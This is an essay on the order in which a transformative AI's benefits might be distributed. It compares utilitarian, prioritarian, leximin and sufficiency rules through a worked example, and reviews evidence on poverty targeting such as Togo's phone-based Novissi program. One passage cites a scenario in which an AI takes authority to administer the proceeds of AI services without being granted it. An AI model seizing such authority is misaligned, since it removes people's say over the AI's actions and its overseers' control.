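# In what order should a transformative AI distribute its benefits?

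## What would an AI be distributing, and why would there be an order?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If it produces great wealth, some people will receive their share before others, and someone will have to choose the order. That order settles who receives benefits first, which benefits come first, and how quickly the rest follow. Moral philosophers have long argued about whether to help the worst-off first, bring everyone up to a minimum, or treat everyone alike. Economists have run large trials of cash payments that bear on this question.

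Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough definition of transformative AI, close to the one above, and a more detailed one. Under the detailed definition, AI qualifies if it can do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that brings about such a transition. It also qualifies if it can do the jobs that earn more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Karnofsky was writing for, later complained that most readers imagined something too small, and that the term "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to a much smaller change. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, define it more strictly, as AI that performs every economically valuable task better than humans.

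How we define transformative AI affects what there is to distribute. An AI that did only the work of scientists might produce cures and leave most wages unchanged. If it did every job, it would also remove the income most people use to buy things, including those cures.

### The kinds of benefit

Cash is the simplest benefit, and universal basic income (UBI) is the best-known way to distribute it. *About basic income*, from the Basic Income Earth Network, sets five conditions for a UBI. The payment comes at regular intervals, in money rather than food or vouchers, to individuals rather than households, to everybody, and without a means test or a requirement to work. A single large grant fails the first condition. A scheme that starts in one province doesn't pay everybody until it reaches all the others, so even a UBI can have an order while it is being introduced.

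Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare UBI with three alternatives. Under universal basic services, the state provides necessities such as food and housing for free. Under universal basic capital, people receive assets, such as shares in AI firms, and live off the dividends. A sovereign wealth fund is in between, since the state owns the assets and passes on what they earn. Alaska's fund pays residents cash, while Norway's pays for public services. Trammell and Ho think the main difference is how much control citizens get over the capital. Some people fear that a state would stop paying a UBI once its citizens' labor was worth little, and shares are harder to take back. Trammell and Ho are not sure this fear is justified, because every rich country already supports large numbers of people who do not work, especially the elderly.

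Growth also affects these benefits differently. Growiec and colleagues point out that a UBI fixed in dollars would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy, which the state could prevent by tying it to output or capital. Universal basic capital grows with the capital stock, but it does little for equality if people can sell their holdings or buy other people's.

A government could also give people computing power, to use or to rent out. Other benefits spread through falling prices, without anyone handing them out. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, described a future in which AI becomes "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", much as the internet did. Falling prices help whoever is already buying, but someone without electricity gains nothing directly from cheap AI. Medical and scientific advances fall in between, because a discovery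 costs almost nothing to copy but someone still has to deliver the treatment to patients.

### Why abundance would still have an order

Production takes time to grow, even in forecasts of very fast growth. In the fastest scenario in *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to economic modeling by the AI company Anthropic, US output grows by 15 percent a year, doubling every 4.5 years and quadrupling in nine. Growiec and colleagues expect physical equipment to limit the pace of growth, because anyone can copy software at once but the chips and robots that run it take time to build. They also note that firms take years to reorganize around a new technology, and that productivity often dips before it rises.

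Delivery is slow too. A drug's formula can be sent across the world in a second, but the doses may need refrigerated trucks and a nurse to give them. Even cash needs a channel, such as a bank branch or a phone network, and whoever sends it needs to know who lives where and whether they have already been paid.

The last problem matters more in some places than in others. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, observes that governments have raised income support very fast when they wanted to. US unemployment benefits, for example, reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020. Those payments went through existing offices, and a country without such offices could not have done the same. Tabarrok's other precedent is Britain's compensation to slaveowners after abolition, a single settlement of roughly 5 percent of GDP. It shows that a state can find the money, but the people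 who had been enslaved received none of it, so it also shows why the order of distribution matters.

The money may be harder to collect than it is now. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that the most a state can raise by taxing labor, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches one. A government that relies on wage taxes would need a new source of revenue, and Korinek and Lockwood look first to consumption taxes.

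A bottleneck here is a case where there will eventually be enough for everyone, but nobody can serve everyone at once. Whoever faces one has to decide which people to serve, which goods to give them, and whether to give now or later. The order in which people are served can differ from one good to another. A remote village might be the first place to receive cash, which can be sent by phone, and the last to get a hospital. Trammell and Ho give the standard reasons for overriding people's own preference for cash over other goods, which are that people may save too little, their choices may affect others, and the state may be able to buy some things more cheaply in bulk. Money spent on people this year can't be invested in robots that would produce more for them next year, but some of those people will die before then.

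It also matters who the distributor is. A state has taxes, courts and voters who can remove its leaders, but its reach usually ends at its border. A company could give away part of its profits. Trammell and Ho include a case in which the owners of the robots support everyone else through philanthropy, though they know of nobody who proposes to rely on that. The distributor could also be an AI system acting under instructions. Growiec and colleagues consider a future in which AI administers the proceeds of AI services itself, either because its human managers granted it the authority or because it took it. People have a say in the order only if the authority was granted, and the instructions then have to contain a rule. An AI with one budget and a long list of people would need a more exact rule than a legislature, which can leave its priorities vague and let many separate budgets settle them.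 Without one, the AI would have to fill the gaps on its own.

### Who holds the gains at the start

Somebody already owns what the AI produces before any distributor acts. Growiec and colleagues expect the owners to be a small group by default, because capital can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs, whereas everyone has exactly one brain, so the capacity to earn wages is spread fairly widely. They cite Gini coefficients for the United States, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything): 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded stock.

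In their model, output requires physical capital and mental work, and either humans or AI can do the mental work. As long as some essential tasks need a human, human labor stays scarce and well paid, and the labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers) settles above zero. Once AI can do all the essential tasks, the labor share falls toward zero. The income workers lose goes to the owners of hardware, because hardware is scarce and software is easy to copy. In the limit only capital earns anything, so the distribution of income depends entirely on who owns capital.

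The US labor share had already fallen to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Reuters puts the range from the Second World War until early this century at 60 to 65 percent. AI does not seem to be the cause of the decline. Barr saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, and Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports the economist Gregory Daco's view that the recent productivity gains predate AI.

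Pay can also hold steady while labor's share of GDP falls, because growth in GDP can make up for the smaller share. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a post by Tabarrok, works through an example in which the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, with 60 percent of income going to labor. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, GDP after ten years is about 34 percent larger than it would have been, and labor's share can drop to about 45 percent before workers as a group lose anything. With growth of 10 percent, the share can drop to 28 percent.

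*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's scenarios, reaches nearly the same result using a detailed model of the US economy up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, the labor share falls from 60 to 45.2 percent, while GDP ends 32.4 percent higher than it would without AI. By the same comparison, total labor income ends 0.5 percent higher and capital income 81.4 percent higher.

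Although the total stays steady, a large share of pay shifts between workers. In the same scenario, the combined pay of people in management, professional, sales and office jobs falls 31 percent below what it would be without AI, and the pay of everyone else rises by nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would make up the loss, but they doubt it would happen on its own. Tabarrok finds this too gloomy, arguing that over ten years many accountants would retire and young people would train as nurses instead, and that a government could compensate workers partly by taxing consumption rather than wages.

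The result also depends on how fast the economy can add capital. When Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital responds only weakly to higher returns, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends 9.2 percent below its path without AI, instead of 9.7 percent above it. Their model also leaves out rapid advances in robotics, so even the extreme scenario stops well short of the AI that Growiec and colleagues have in mind, which can do everything. The two accounts therefore disagree less than they seem to. In both, capital owners hold most of the new wealth at the start. They leave open whether workers as a group would become worse off while they waited for a share, or would only miss out on a gain. The labor total does not include people who earn no wages, or people in countries that own little of the capital.

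### What a dollar does for different people

To choose an order, a distributor needs some view of how much good a dollar does for each person. Economists generally assume diminishing marginal utility, which means that an extra dollar adds less wellbeing the richer a person already is. A common way to make this exact is to set wellbeing equal to the natural logarithm of income:

wellbeing = ln(income)

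Doubling an income *y* then adds ln(2*y*) − ln(*y*) = ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever *y* was. A rise from $500 to $1,000 counts for as much as a rise from $40,000 to $80,000, although the second costs eighty times as much. The logarithm is an assumption about how income affects people's lives, and a curve that bent more or less sharply would give different results. It also fails near zero, where losing the last few dollars counts as infinitely bad.

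Much of the best evidence on what money does for people comes from randomized experiments, in which researchers use a lottery to decide who in a group receives something, such as a monthly payment. Because only chance separated the recipients from the rest, researchers can attribute later differences between them to the payment, provided the differences are too large to be luck.

### Four people and $3,000

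We can compare rules for the order of distribution with a small example. Four people, A, B, C and D, have yearly incomes of $500, $2,000, $8,000 and $40,000. An AI has $3,000 to spend on them in year 1, and the sum doubles every year after that. A lives in a remote place, so the AI must spend $2 for every $1 that reaches A. The others receive the full amount the AI spends on them.

| Person | Yearly income | Cost of doubling it | Wellbeing added by the first $100 spent |
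|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 | $1,000 | 0.095 |
| B | $2,000 | $2,000 | 0.049 |
| C | $8,000 | $8,000 | 0.012 |
| D | $40,000 | $40,000 | 0.0025 |

The last column uses the logarithm. A receives only $50 of the first $100, but that is a tenth of A's income, while the full $100 is a twentieth of B's income.

Each year's money tops up the original incomes, so A starts year 2 at $500 again whatever happened in year 1. This rules out saving and investment, so the only question is which people to serve with the money at hand. The example also assumes that the AI knows everyone's income and that paying one person doesn't affect the other three, though real distributors can't count on either.

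Doubling all four incomes would cost $51,000. The AI has $48,000 in year 5 and $96,000 in year 6, so it can't double them all until year 6. The $3,000 it has in year 1 would double the incomes of A and B and leave nothing for C or D. The choice is harder because A, the poorest, lives in a remote place, and half of what the AI spends on A is lost on the way. If we measure benefit by the logarithm of income, the first dollar spent still does twice as much for A as for B. It would do equal good for both only if getting $1 to A cost $4.

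## Should the worst-off come first?

People who agree that a distributor should start with the poorest may have different reasons. A utilitarian, who wants the most total wellbeing, starts there because a dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Under the priority principle, a gain also counts for more when it goes to someone worse off, so the poorest can come first even when the same money would benefit someone else more.

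The philosopher Derek Parfit separated these reasons in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, using a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. If the family moves to the city, where the disabled child can get treatment, the healthy child will have a wellbeing of 20 and the disabled child 10. If they move to a suburb, the figures will be 25 and 9. A utilitarian would choose the suburb because its total is higher, at 34 rather than 30. Nagel thought the disabled child's smaller gain was more urgent, and what Parfit called the Priority View would explain why: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Parfit's numbers measure wellbeing rather than money, so they already account for money doing less for the rich, and the Priority View gives the worse off extra weight beyond that.

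### The formula

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the standard version. Utilitarianism scores an outcome by adding up each person's wellbeing, *w*. Priority puts each person's wellbeing through a function *g* before adding:

utilitarianism: w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

priority: g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

The function must be increasing, so that a gain to anyone improves the outcome. It must also be strictly concave, so that the same gain adds less when it goes to someone who is better off.

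Many functions fit this description, and they can rank the same options differently. If *g* is the square root, the city scores 7.63 and the suburb 8.00, so a parent who gives this mild degree of priority still moves to the suburb. With g(w) = −1/w, which bends more sharply, the city scores slightly higher. Parfit accepted that the Priority View does not settle how much priority to give, and left that to judgment. Someone would need to choose the function for an AI dividing up a budget.

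Leximin ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does, and by the second worst-off only if there is a tie, so it needs no function. It ranks the city higher because the worst-off person has 10 there and 9 in the suburb, and it would still do so if the suburb gave the healthy child 1,000.

### Dividing the first $3,000

In the example with A, B, C and D, wellbeing is the logarithm of income. If B's income is *b*, a dollar spent on B adds 1/*b*. A dollar spent on A, whose income is *a*, adds only 1/(2*a*), because half of it never arrives. A utilitarian keeps spending on whichever person gains more until the two are equal, which happens when *b* = 2*a*. The budget does the rest:

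2(*a* − 500) + (*b* − 2,000) = 3,000

So A ends year 1 with $1,500 and B with $3,000.

For priority, take g(w) = −e^(−w), which equals −1/income when wellbeing is the logarithm of income. A dollar adds 1/*b*² if it goes to B and 1/(2*a*²) if it goes to A, so the best split has *b* = √2 × *a*, or about $1,757 for A and $2,485 for B. Leximin raises A's income until it equals B's, which uses the whole $3,000 and leaves both at $2,000.

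| Rule | A's income, year 1 | B's income, year 1 | A comes first unless $1 delivered costs more than | Budget above which C gets something | Budget above which D gets something |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | $1,500 | $3,000 | $4 | $13,000 | $109,000 |
| Priority | $1,757 | $2,485 | $16 | $16,314 | $125,569 |
| Leximin | $2,000 | $2,000 | no limit | $21,000 | $149,000 |

The rules differ here only because A is expensive to reach. If a dollar spent on A delivered a full dollar, all three rules would bring A and B to $2,750 each, because whoever had less would gain more from the next dollar and have the stronger claim to it. This assumes that A and B would benefit equally from money at the same income. If A had a disability and got less out of each dollar, the rules would differ again.

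The three rules also agree on when C and D first receive something. C does in year 4, when the budget rises from $12,000 to $24,000, and D does in year 7, when it rises from $96,000 to $192,000. The budget doubles each year, so it passes the thresholds for all three rules in the same year. If it grew by 10 percent a year instead, C would wait until year 17 under utilitarianism, year 19 under priority and year 22 under leximin.

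Fast growth therefore narrows the dispute about who waits and for how long, but it does much less to narrow the dispute about shares. As long as A costs twice as much to reach as B, a utilitarian leaves A with half as much income as B, in year 7 as well as in year 1.

### Why give the worse-off extra weight?

Suppose we could take some wellbeing from a better-off person and give exactly that amount to a worse-off person, without reversing their positions. Prioritarians count this as an improvement, while utilitarians are indifferent because the total stays the same. The philosopher Matthew Adler defends the prioritarian judgment by comparing the two people's claims. On his account, each person has a claim to whichever outcome is better for them. Here one person's gain equals the other's loss, so if a person's level of wellbeing has any bearing on the strength of their claim, the worse-off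 person's claim is stronger. A utilitarian will reply that only the size of the gain matters. The disagreement is about a basic intuition, and it is hard to see what further argument could settle it.

John Broome has questioned whether utilitarianism and prioritarianism are really different views. If we had defined wellbeing as −1/income, plain utilitarianism would also have given A $1,757. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that we should first decide how to measure wellbeing, on independent grounds, and only then ask whether to add priority. That seems right, and it matters in practice because evidence about how much money improves lives at different incomes could show that the logarithm is wrong, but not that −e^(−w) is the wrong amount of priority.

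Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, reaches a similar view by another route. Imagine choosing between societies without knowing which person you will be. Buchak argues that you should give extra weight to the worse possibilities, and the resulting rule weights people by their rank. It falls between the view of John Harsanyi, who weighted everyone equally, and that of John Rawls, who looked only at the worst-off. (What real people choose in such a position is a matter for experiments.)

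One of Buchak's illustrative weightings gives four people weights of 7, 5, 3 and 1, from worst-off to best-off. A would end up with $1,750 and B with $2,500, almost the same as under priority. But if C and D did not exist, the weights would be 3 and 1, and A and B would end up with $2,000 each. The division between A and B would therefore depend on two people who receive nothing either way. This doesn't happen with the priority formula, because people the choice doesn't affect drop out of the sum. That also makes the formula easier to use, since a distributor only needs to know about the people it might serve.

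### How far should priority go?

Leximin never gives up a benefit to the worst-off for larger benefits to others, which leads to strange results. The encyclopedia describes a group of people with a serious chronic illness, one of whom, Darsh, also gets headaches and so is slightly worse off than the others. A pill could either stop Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Leximin requires giving it to Darsh, however large the group is. Likewise, if getting $1 to A cost $1,000, leximin would require spending the whole $3,000 to give A $3.

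One advantage of leximin is that it only requires us to know who is worse off than whom, not by how much. Parfit doubted that precise differences in wellbeing exist even in principle. But a distributor can be very unsure how much better off B is than A and still be confident that $3 for A is worth less than $3,000 for B.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve have raised a problem about risk for priority itself. Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal chances, and must choose a treatment before knowing which. One treatment would leave Anandi at a wellbeing of 4 if the impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight. The other would give 2 or 10. The second has the higher average, 6 against 5.5, so it looks like the better choice for Anandi. But if we take square roots before averaging, the safer treatment wins, by 2.32 to 2.29. Nobody else is involved, so it is unclear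 why a principle about fairness between people should overrule what is best for Anandi. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the principle wrongly treats one person's possible futures as if they were the lives of different people.

One reply is to average each person's possible outcomes first and apply *g* afterwards. Anandi then gets the riskier treatment, but this version of priority has a problem in other cases. Suppose one policy uses a coin toss to leave one of two people at 80 and the other at 20, while a second policy gives both 50 for certain. Each person averages 50 under either policy, so this version of priority ranks the policies equally, even though it ranks 50 and 50 above 80 and 20 whichever way the coin lands. Every version of priority must either sometimes overrule what is best for each person in advance or sometimes fail to prefer a policy that is certain to turn out better.

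Other defenders of priority apply it only when people's interests conflict, so it would not apply to Anandi's case. The implications are less clear for a distributor choosing one treatment for a million people in her position. If their risks are independent, the riskier treatment offers each of them better prospects, but it is also nearly certain to leave about half a million people at 2 who could have been at 4.

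### Worst-off now, or over a whole life?

Parfit noted that "worse off" could mean worse off at the moment or worse off over a whole life, and that we could rank needs by urgency instead of ranking people. Nagel and Rawls compared whole lives, as most work on priority now does.

Judging who is worst off over whole lives, rather than at present, can favor either the old or the young. Take a man of 75 and a woman of 20 who have both always lived on $500 a year. At present they are equally badly off. But if wealth is growing fast, she will probably enjoy decades of plenty, while he will be lucky to see a few years of it. Over their whole lives he is worse off, so on this view he should be paid first. Now suppose the benefit is a scarce treatment, without which either of them would die this year. He has already had 75 years of life and she has had 20, so the same principle puts her first.

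The whole-life view can also be harsh. A widow who lived comfortably until last year might be the poorest person in her village today and still be among the last to receive benefits. Parfit discussed a choice between slightly relieving a painful illness among the rich and giving the poor seaside holidays, where the holidays would be the greater benefit. He didn't think it absurd to relieve the pain first, but he set that view aside because it ranks needs rather than people.

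A distributor could reasonably prioritize people by their present need when giving out food and emergency cash, where waiting may be fatal, and by how well off they are over their whole lives when giving out larger and slower benefits such as pensions. It would rarely know enough about people's pasts to do much more than that.

### Finding the poorest

Even present need is hard to observe. In poor countries much work is informal and many families eat what they grow, so the state has no record of most people's incomes. According to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), household surveys typically cover between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of a country's population. Many governments therefore use a proxy means test. They measure consumption in a small sample and work out which visible facts predict it, such as what a house is made of. They then use those facts to estimate everyone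 else's consumption.

The scores are rough, and moving the cutoff to reduce one kind of error increases the other. In Indonesia and Peru, a test that reached 80 percent of the households it was meant for would also pay between 22 and 31 percent of the rest. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) warn that household data may also be a poor guide to how individual members live, so even an accurate score could miss a hungry person in a comfortable home.

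In 2020, Togo's government wanted to extend Novissi to the rural poor. The pandemic program paid people about $10 every two weeks through their phones. The government had enough money to cover 29 percent of the people in the 100 poorest cantons (the smallest administrative areas), but it had no register of who was poor. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers surveyed a sample of phone users, trained a model to predict poverty from patterns of phone use, and used it to rank subscribers.

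The phone model missed 53 percent of the poorest 29 percent, but the other methods available to the government would have missed between 59 and 78 percent, and choosing people at random would have missed about 70 percent. Novissi's original rule of paying informal workers would have missed the most, making it worse than random selection in these areas. In a simulation of a national program, the phone model missed 50 percent of the poorest and an ideal proxy means test missed 37 percent, but Togo had no register on which to run such a test.

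Aiken and colleagues had no consumption data for rural areas, so their rural figures rely on a proxy score for poverty that explains only about 48 percent of the variation in consumption. With data about 18 months old, the model lost nearly all its advantage over choosing by area.

The model was one of several hurdles. In rural areas, 71 percent of men owned a phone but only 33 percent of women did, and a better algorithm would not have helped people without one. Around 40 percent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 percent of those who tried eventually succeeded. If we multiply the rates for the six hurdles the researchers list, treating them as independent, only 4 to 13 percent of the people Novissi was meant for would have cleared every one. The true share is probably higher, because people who fail at one hurdle tend to fail at others.

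*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) found mixed results across four countries. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.59 in Togo but 0.20 in a sample of rural households in one Afghan province. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, predictions were weaker within rural areas than across the whole country, because the models partly detect the difference between town and countryside. This is consistent with the finding that phone data helped most in rural Togo, because when everyone is similarly poor, choosing by area loses even more accuracy than the phone model does.

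Phone data can also supplement survey data. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, describes a study of an Afghan program for the very poor. The study scored each method by how often it would rank a randomly chosen ultra-poor household as poorer than one that was not ultra-poor. Guessing would score 0.5. Phone data scored 0.68, a list of household assets scored 0.73, and phone and survey data together scored 0.78.

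Phone data also reflects lasting poverty better than short-term hardship. Across the four countries, the correlation was close to zero for income and at most 0.17 for food security. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial of Novissi's payments. Surveys showed that recipients had more secure food supplies and better mental health, but estimates from phone data did not detect these gains. A distributor that updated its list from phone data alone might keep paying the same people after others had become worse off.

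Bad data distorts leximin most. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) points out that if a program treats its estimates as exact, errors in them directly create differences in what people receive. Leximin gives everything to whoever is estimated to be worst off, and the lowest estimate on a long list is likely to be too low.

Better data costs money that could have gone to the poor. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) puts a scorecard survey in Ethiopia at $13 per household, adjusted for local prices, and considers transfers of $100. Surveying eight households therefore costs about as much as one transfer.

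For the rules compared above, a targeting error works much like A's delivery cost. In rural Togo, 47 percent of the people the model selected were among the poorest 29 percent, so the government spent about $2.13 for each $1 that reached that group. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that cutting extreme poverty to 1 percent in 34 countries would cost $211 billion a year, four times the cost with perfect information. In the example, a utilitarian stops putting A first at $4, while the priority rule continues up to $16. The comparison overstates the loss from targeting errors, though, because money that misses the very poorest mostly reaches other people, many of them also poor, whereas money lost on the way to A helps nobody.

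These errors do not make a strong case for paying everyone at once. The $211 billion is 19 percent of the cost of paying everyone in those countries a poverty-line income. In Aiken and colleagues' simulations for Togo, every targeting method produced more total welfare than dividing the same budget into tiny payments to everyone, as long as the number of recipients was well chosen. The simulations did not account for any anger among poor people who are wrongly left out.

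The case for skipping the search for the poorest households is strongest where nearly everyone is poor. In some of the poorest countries, paying everyone costs little more than the best targeted policy. Choosing recipients only by area, without scoring households, would raise the $211 billion cost by 45 percent. If the budget doubled every year, it would grow by that much in a little over six months, so delaying payments any longer than that to survey households would lose more time than it saved.

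## Should everyone reach a minimum before anyone gets more?

Under the priority principle, a person's claim to more money weakens as they become better off, but it never disappears. Supporters of the sufficiency principle think that people have enough at some level, and that getting everyone to that level should come first. This principle might suit a distributor with a growing budget, because getting everyone to that level is a task it can complete.

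The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out the modern version in his 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal*. If everyone had enough, he argued, it would be "of no moral consequence" that some had more than others. On his account, people have enough money when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be. Timmer (2021) uses this account to define the view in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*.

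The idea that everyone should reach a minimum before anyone gets more combines two claims, which the philosopher Paula Casal separated in 2007 and restates in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* (2024). The positive claim is that everyone should have enough to be free from deprivation. The negative claim is that once everyone does, further principles such as equality and priority no longer matter. Few philosophers reject the positive claim entirely, so most of the argument is about the negative one. *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields, 2012) replaces the negative claim with a weaker one, that once people have enough, our reasons for giving them more don't disappear but do change in kind.

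Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, derived a threshold from cases in which giving priority to the worse off goes wrong. Suppose ten people have a wellbeing of 1 and 15,000 people have 98. We can raise each of the ten to 51, or give each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate, which raises them to 99. If a gain from 1 to 2 has a weight of 100, a gain from 2 to 3 a weight of 99, and so on, helping the ten scores 37,750 and the chocolates score 45,000. Steeper weights would put the ten first, but a large enough group getting chocolates would reverse the result again.

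Crisp also thought that priority makes little sense among the well-off. In what he called the Beverly Hills case, we can give fine wine to ten rich people or to 10,000 even richer ones, and everyone who gets it benefits equally. Crisp saw no reason to favor the ten for being slightly less rich, even if the groups were the same size.

Crisp's own rule gives absolute priority to people below a threshold, unless the benefit to them would be trivial. Below the line it works like the priority principle, and above the line nobody has priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formula for this kind of view, using two scores and a threshold *t*:

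first score: g(min(w₁, t)) + … + g(min(wₙ, t))

second score: max(w₁, t) + … + max(wₙ, t)

We give each outcome two scores. The first is the priority formula with everyone's wellbeing capped at the threshold, so gains above the threshold add nothing to it. The second adds up wellbeing above the threshold, as a utilitarian would. We rank outcomes by the first score and use the second only to break ties.

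A prioritarian could also accept the line. Brown (2005), in *Priority or Sufficiency …or Both?*, concedes Crisp's objections to the versions of priority that Crisp considered, but proposes one that avoids them. According to the encyclopedia, this version keeps the absolute priority for people below the line and still favors the worse-off above it. Helping the ten people at 1 then comes before giving out any number of chocolates. That leaves Crisp with only the intuition about Beverly Hills, which not everyone will share.

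### Who comes first below the line?

A threshold doesn't determine whom to help while the distributor can't yet bring everyone up to it. If the threshold in the example is $4,000, A and B are both below it. B needs $2,000 to reach it. A needs $3,500, which would cost $7,000 to deliver, but the AI has only $3,000 in year 1.

If the AI tries to leave as few people as possible below the line, it lifts B to $4,000. The remaining $1,000 isn't enough to bring A up to the line, so under this rule the AI has no more reason to spend it on A than on D. If the AI instead tries to minimize the total shortfall, B again gets the first $2,000, because a dollar spent on B cuts the total by a dollar, while a dollar spent on A cuts it by 50 cents. The last $1,000 then goes to A, raising A from $500 to $1,000.

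*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) analyzes both of these rules and a third that reduces the largest shortfall first. The third rule works like leximin up to the threshold and leaves A and B with $2,000 each. Crisp's rule, with the same function *g* as before, gives the same result as the priority principle.

| Rule | A, year 1 | B, year 1 | A, year 2 | B, year 2 |
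|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest people below $4,000 (leftover money to A) | $1,000 | $4,000 | $2,500 | $4,000 |
| Smallest total shortfall | $1,000 | $4,000 | $2,500 | $4,000 |
| Crisp's priority below the line | $1,757 | $2,485 | $2,636 | $3,728 |
| Largest shortfall first | $2,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The result for total shortfall depends on measuring it in dollars. If we measure it in wellbeing, using the logarithm, this rule splits the first $3,000 just as utilitarianism does.

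Every rule in the table gets both A and B to $4,000 in year 3, when the budget is $12,000 and the job costs $9,000. So the dispute lasts two years. If the budget grew by 10 percent a year, the dispute would last until year 13, and A would spend most of that time far behind B.

Critics object that counting heads sacrifices the poorest to people who are nearly at the line. But Frankfurt had a reason for counting heads. Suppose ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and there are only forty units. Equal shares of four units would save nobody, while giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. Half a course of medicine may do nothing, but money usually helps even when it doesn't bring someone up to the line. Half of the $3,500 that A lacks would leave A with $2,250 instead of $500. A distributor could therefore reasonably count heads when giving out treatments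 but not when giving out money. It would have to make that choice deliberately, because governments often report poverty as the share of people below a line, and an AI told to cut that share as fast as possible would be counting heads even if nobody intended it to.

According to Basili and colleagues, many philosophers, including some who support sufficiency, reject headcounts as a guide to policy. Timmer points out that "priority for people below the line" is ambiguous. It can mean favoring any benefit to them or favoring benefits that lift someone over the line. A sufficientarian has to decide which matters more when the two conflict, as they do with A and B.

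Not all sufficientarians agree that A has the stronger claim, either. Benbaji, in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, denies that the worse-off of two people below the line must get any priority. Benbaji has also proposed several thresholds, with the lower ones being more urgent. If the example had a second threshold at $1,000, the AI would first spend $1,000 to bring A up to it, and could then spend the other $2,000 to bring B to $4,000. Both would end the year with the same incomes as under the headcount rule, but A would be paid first.

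### Where should the line go?

If the minimum is $1,000 a year, which is a little under $3 a day and close to the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, only A is below it. The AI can raise A to the minimum in year 1 and have $2,000 left. If the minimum is $4,000, everyone reaches it in year 3. If it is $10,000, C also needs help, the total cost is $29,000, and the AI finishes in year 5. The choice of minimum can therefore matter more to C than the choice between utilitarianism, priority and leximin did.

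A low line covers hunger and untreated disease, so it is hard to deny that everyone should reach it. But people just above it are still poor, so it is hard to believe that distribution stops mattering there. A high line, such as Frankfurt's standard of contentment, has the opposite problem, since it puts a starving person and a mildly dissatisfied one in the same category. Basili and colleagues describe how the philosopher Robert Huseby responded by using two lines. In his later version, people below the lower line have priority, and distribution stops mattering only above the upper one.

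Casal prefers to base the line on needs, because needs are urgent and can be fully met. Once a starving stranger has eaten enough, more food does no good. Crisp thought needs would set the line too low. In a society of very rich people and a poor minority whose needs were all met, compassion would still be a reason to transfer some money to the poor, even if they spent it on things they didn't need. In *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, Axelsen and Nielsen define having enough as being free from duress, and use this definition to defend the negative claim.

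Other philosophers set the threshold in terms of capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do or be. Basili and colleagues use a model in which each capability has a few observable levels and a society can accept more than one combination as enough. The society might accept level 2 in both health care and schooling, or level 3 in health care with level 1 in schooling. Someone with the best schooling and no health care would still fall below the threshold. This kind of threshold would suit an AI that distributes several kinds of benefit, since an income of $4,000 does little for a sick person with no clinic nearby.

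Any of these lines can look arbitrary, since it could give someone with $3,990 absolute priority over someone with $4,010. Basili and colleagues partly answer this objection with a proof about yes-or-no judgments of whether each person has enough. They assume that having more never changes a yes to a no, that everyone faces the same standard, and that the judgment about one person doesn't depend on what others have. They prove that any set of judgments meeting these conditions is equivalent to using a threshold or a set of alternative thresholds. So anyone who wants to make judgments of this kind needs a line, though the proof doesn't establish where to put it.

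Timmer replies that other theories face the same complaint. John Rawls, for example, also drew a sharp boundary when he gave basic liberties absolute priority over income. This is a fair point, but liberty and income are different goods, while $3,990 and $4,010 are amounts of the same good. A better reply would be to give people below the boundary extra weight instead of absolute priority, which would make the boundary matter less.

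Someone still has to set the minimum. Crisp appealed to an impartial and compassionate spectator, and Timmer has suggested fair democratic procedures. Basili and colleagues show that majority voting can work if each voter has a favorite minimum and likes others less the further they are from it. If three voters favor $1,000, $4,000 and $10,000, the majority settles on $4,000, and the third voter can't raise it by pretending to want $20,000.

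Voters who have something at stake might not have preferences like that. C, who has $8,000, gets nothing from a $4,000 line and has to wait while the AI brings others up to it. C might prefer a $1,000 line, which everyone would reach sooner, or a $10,000 line, which would include C. If C prefers both to the $4,000 line, the guarantee against strategic voting no longer holds.

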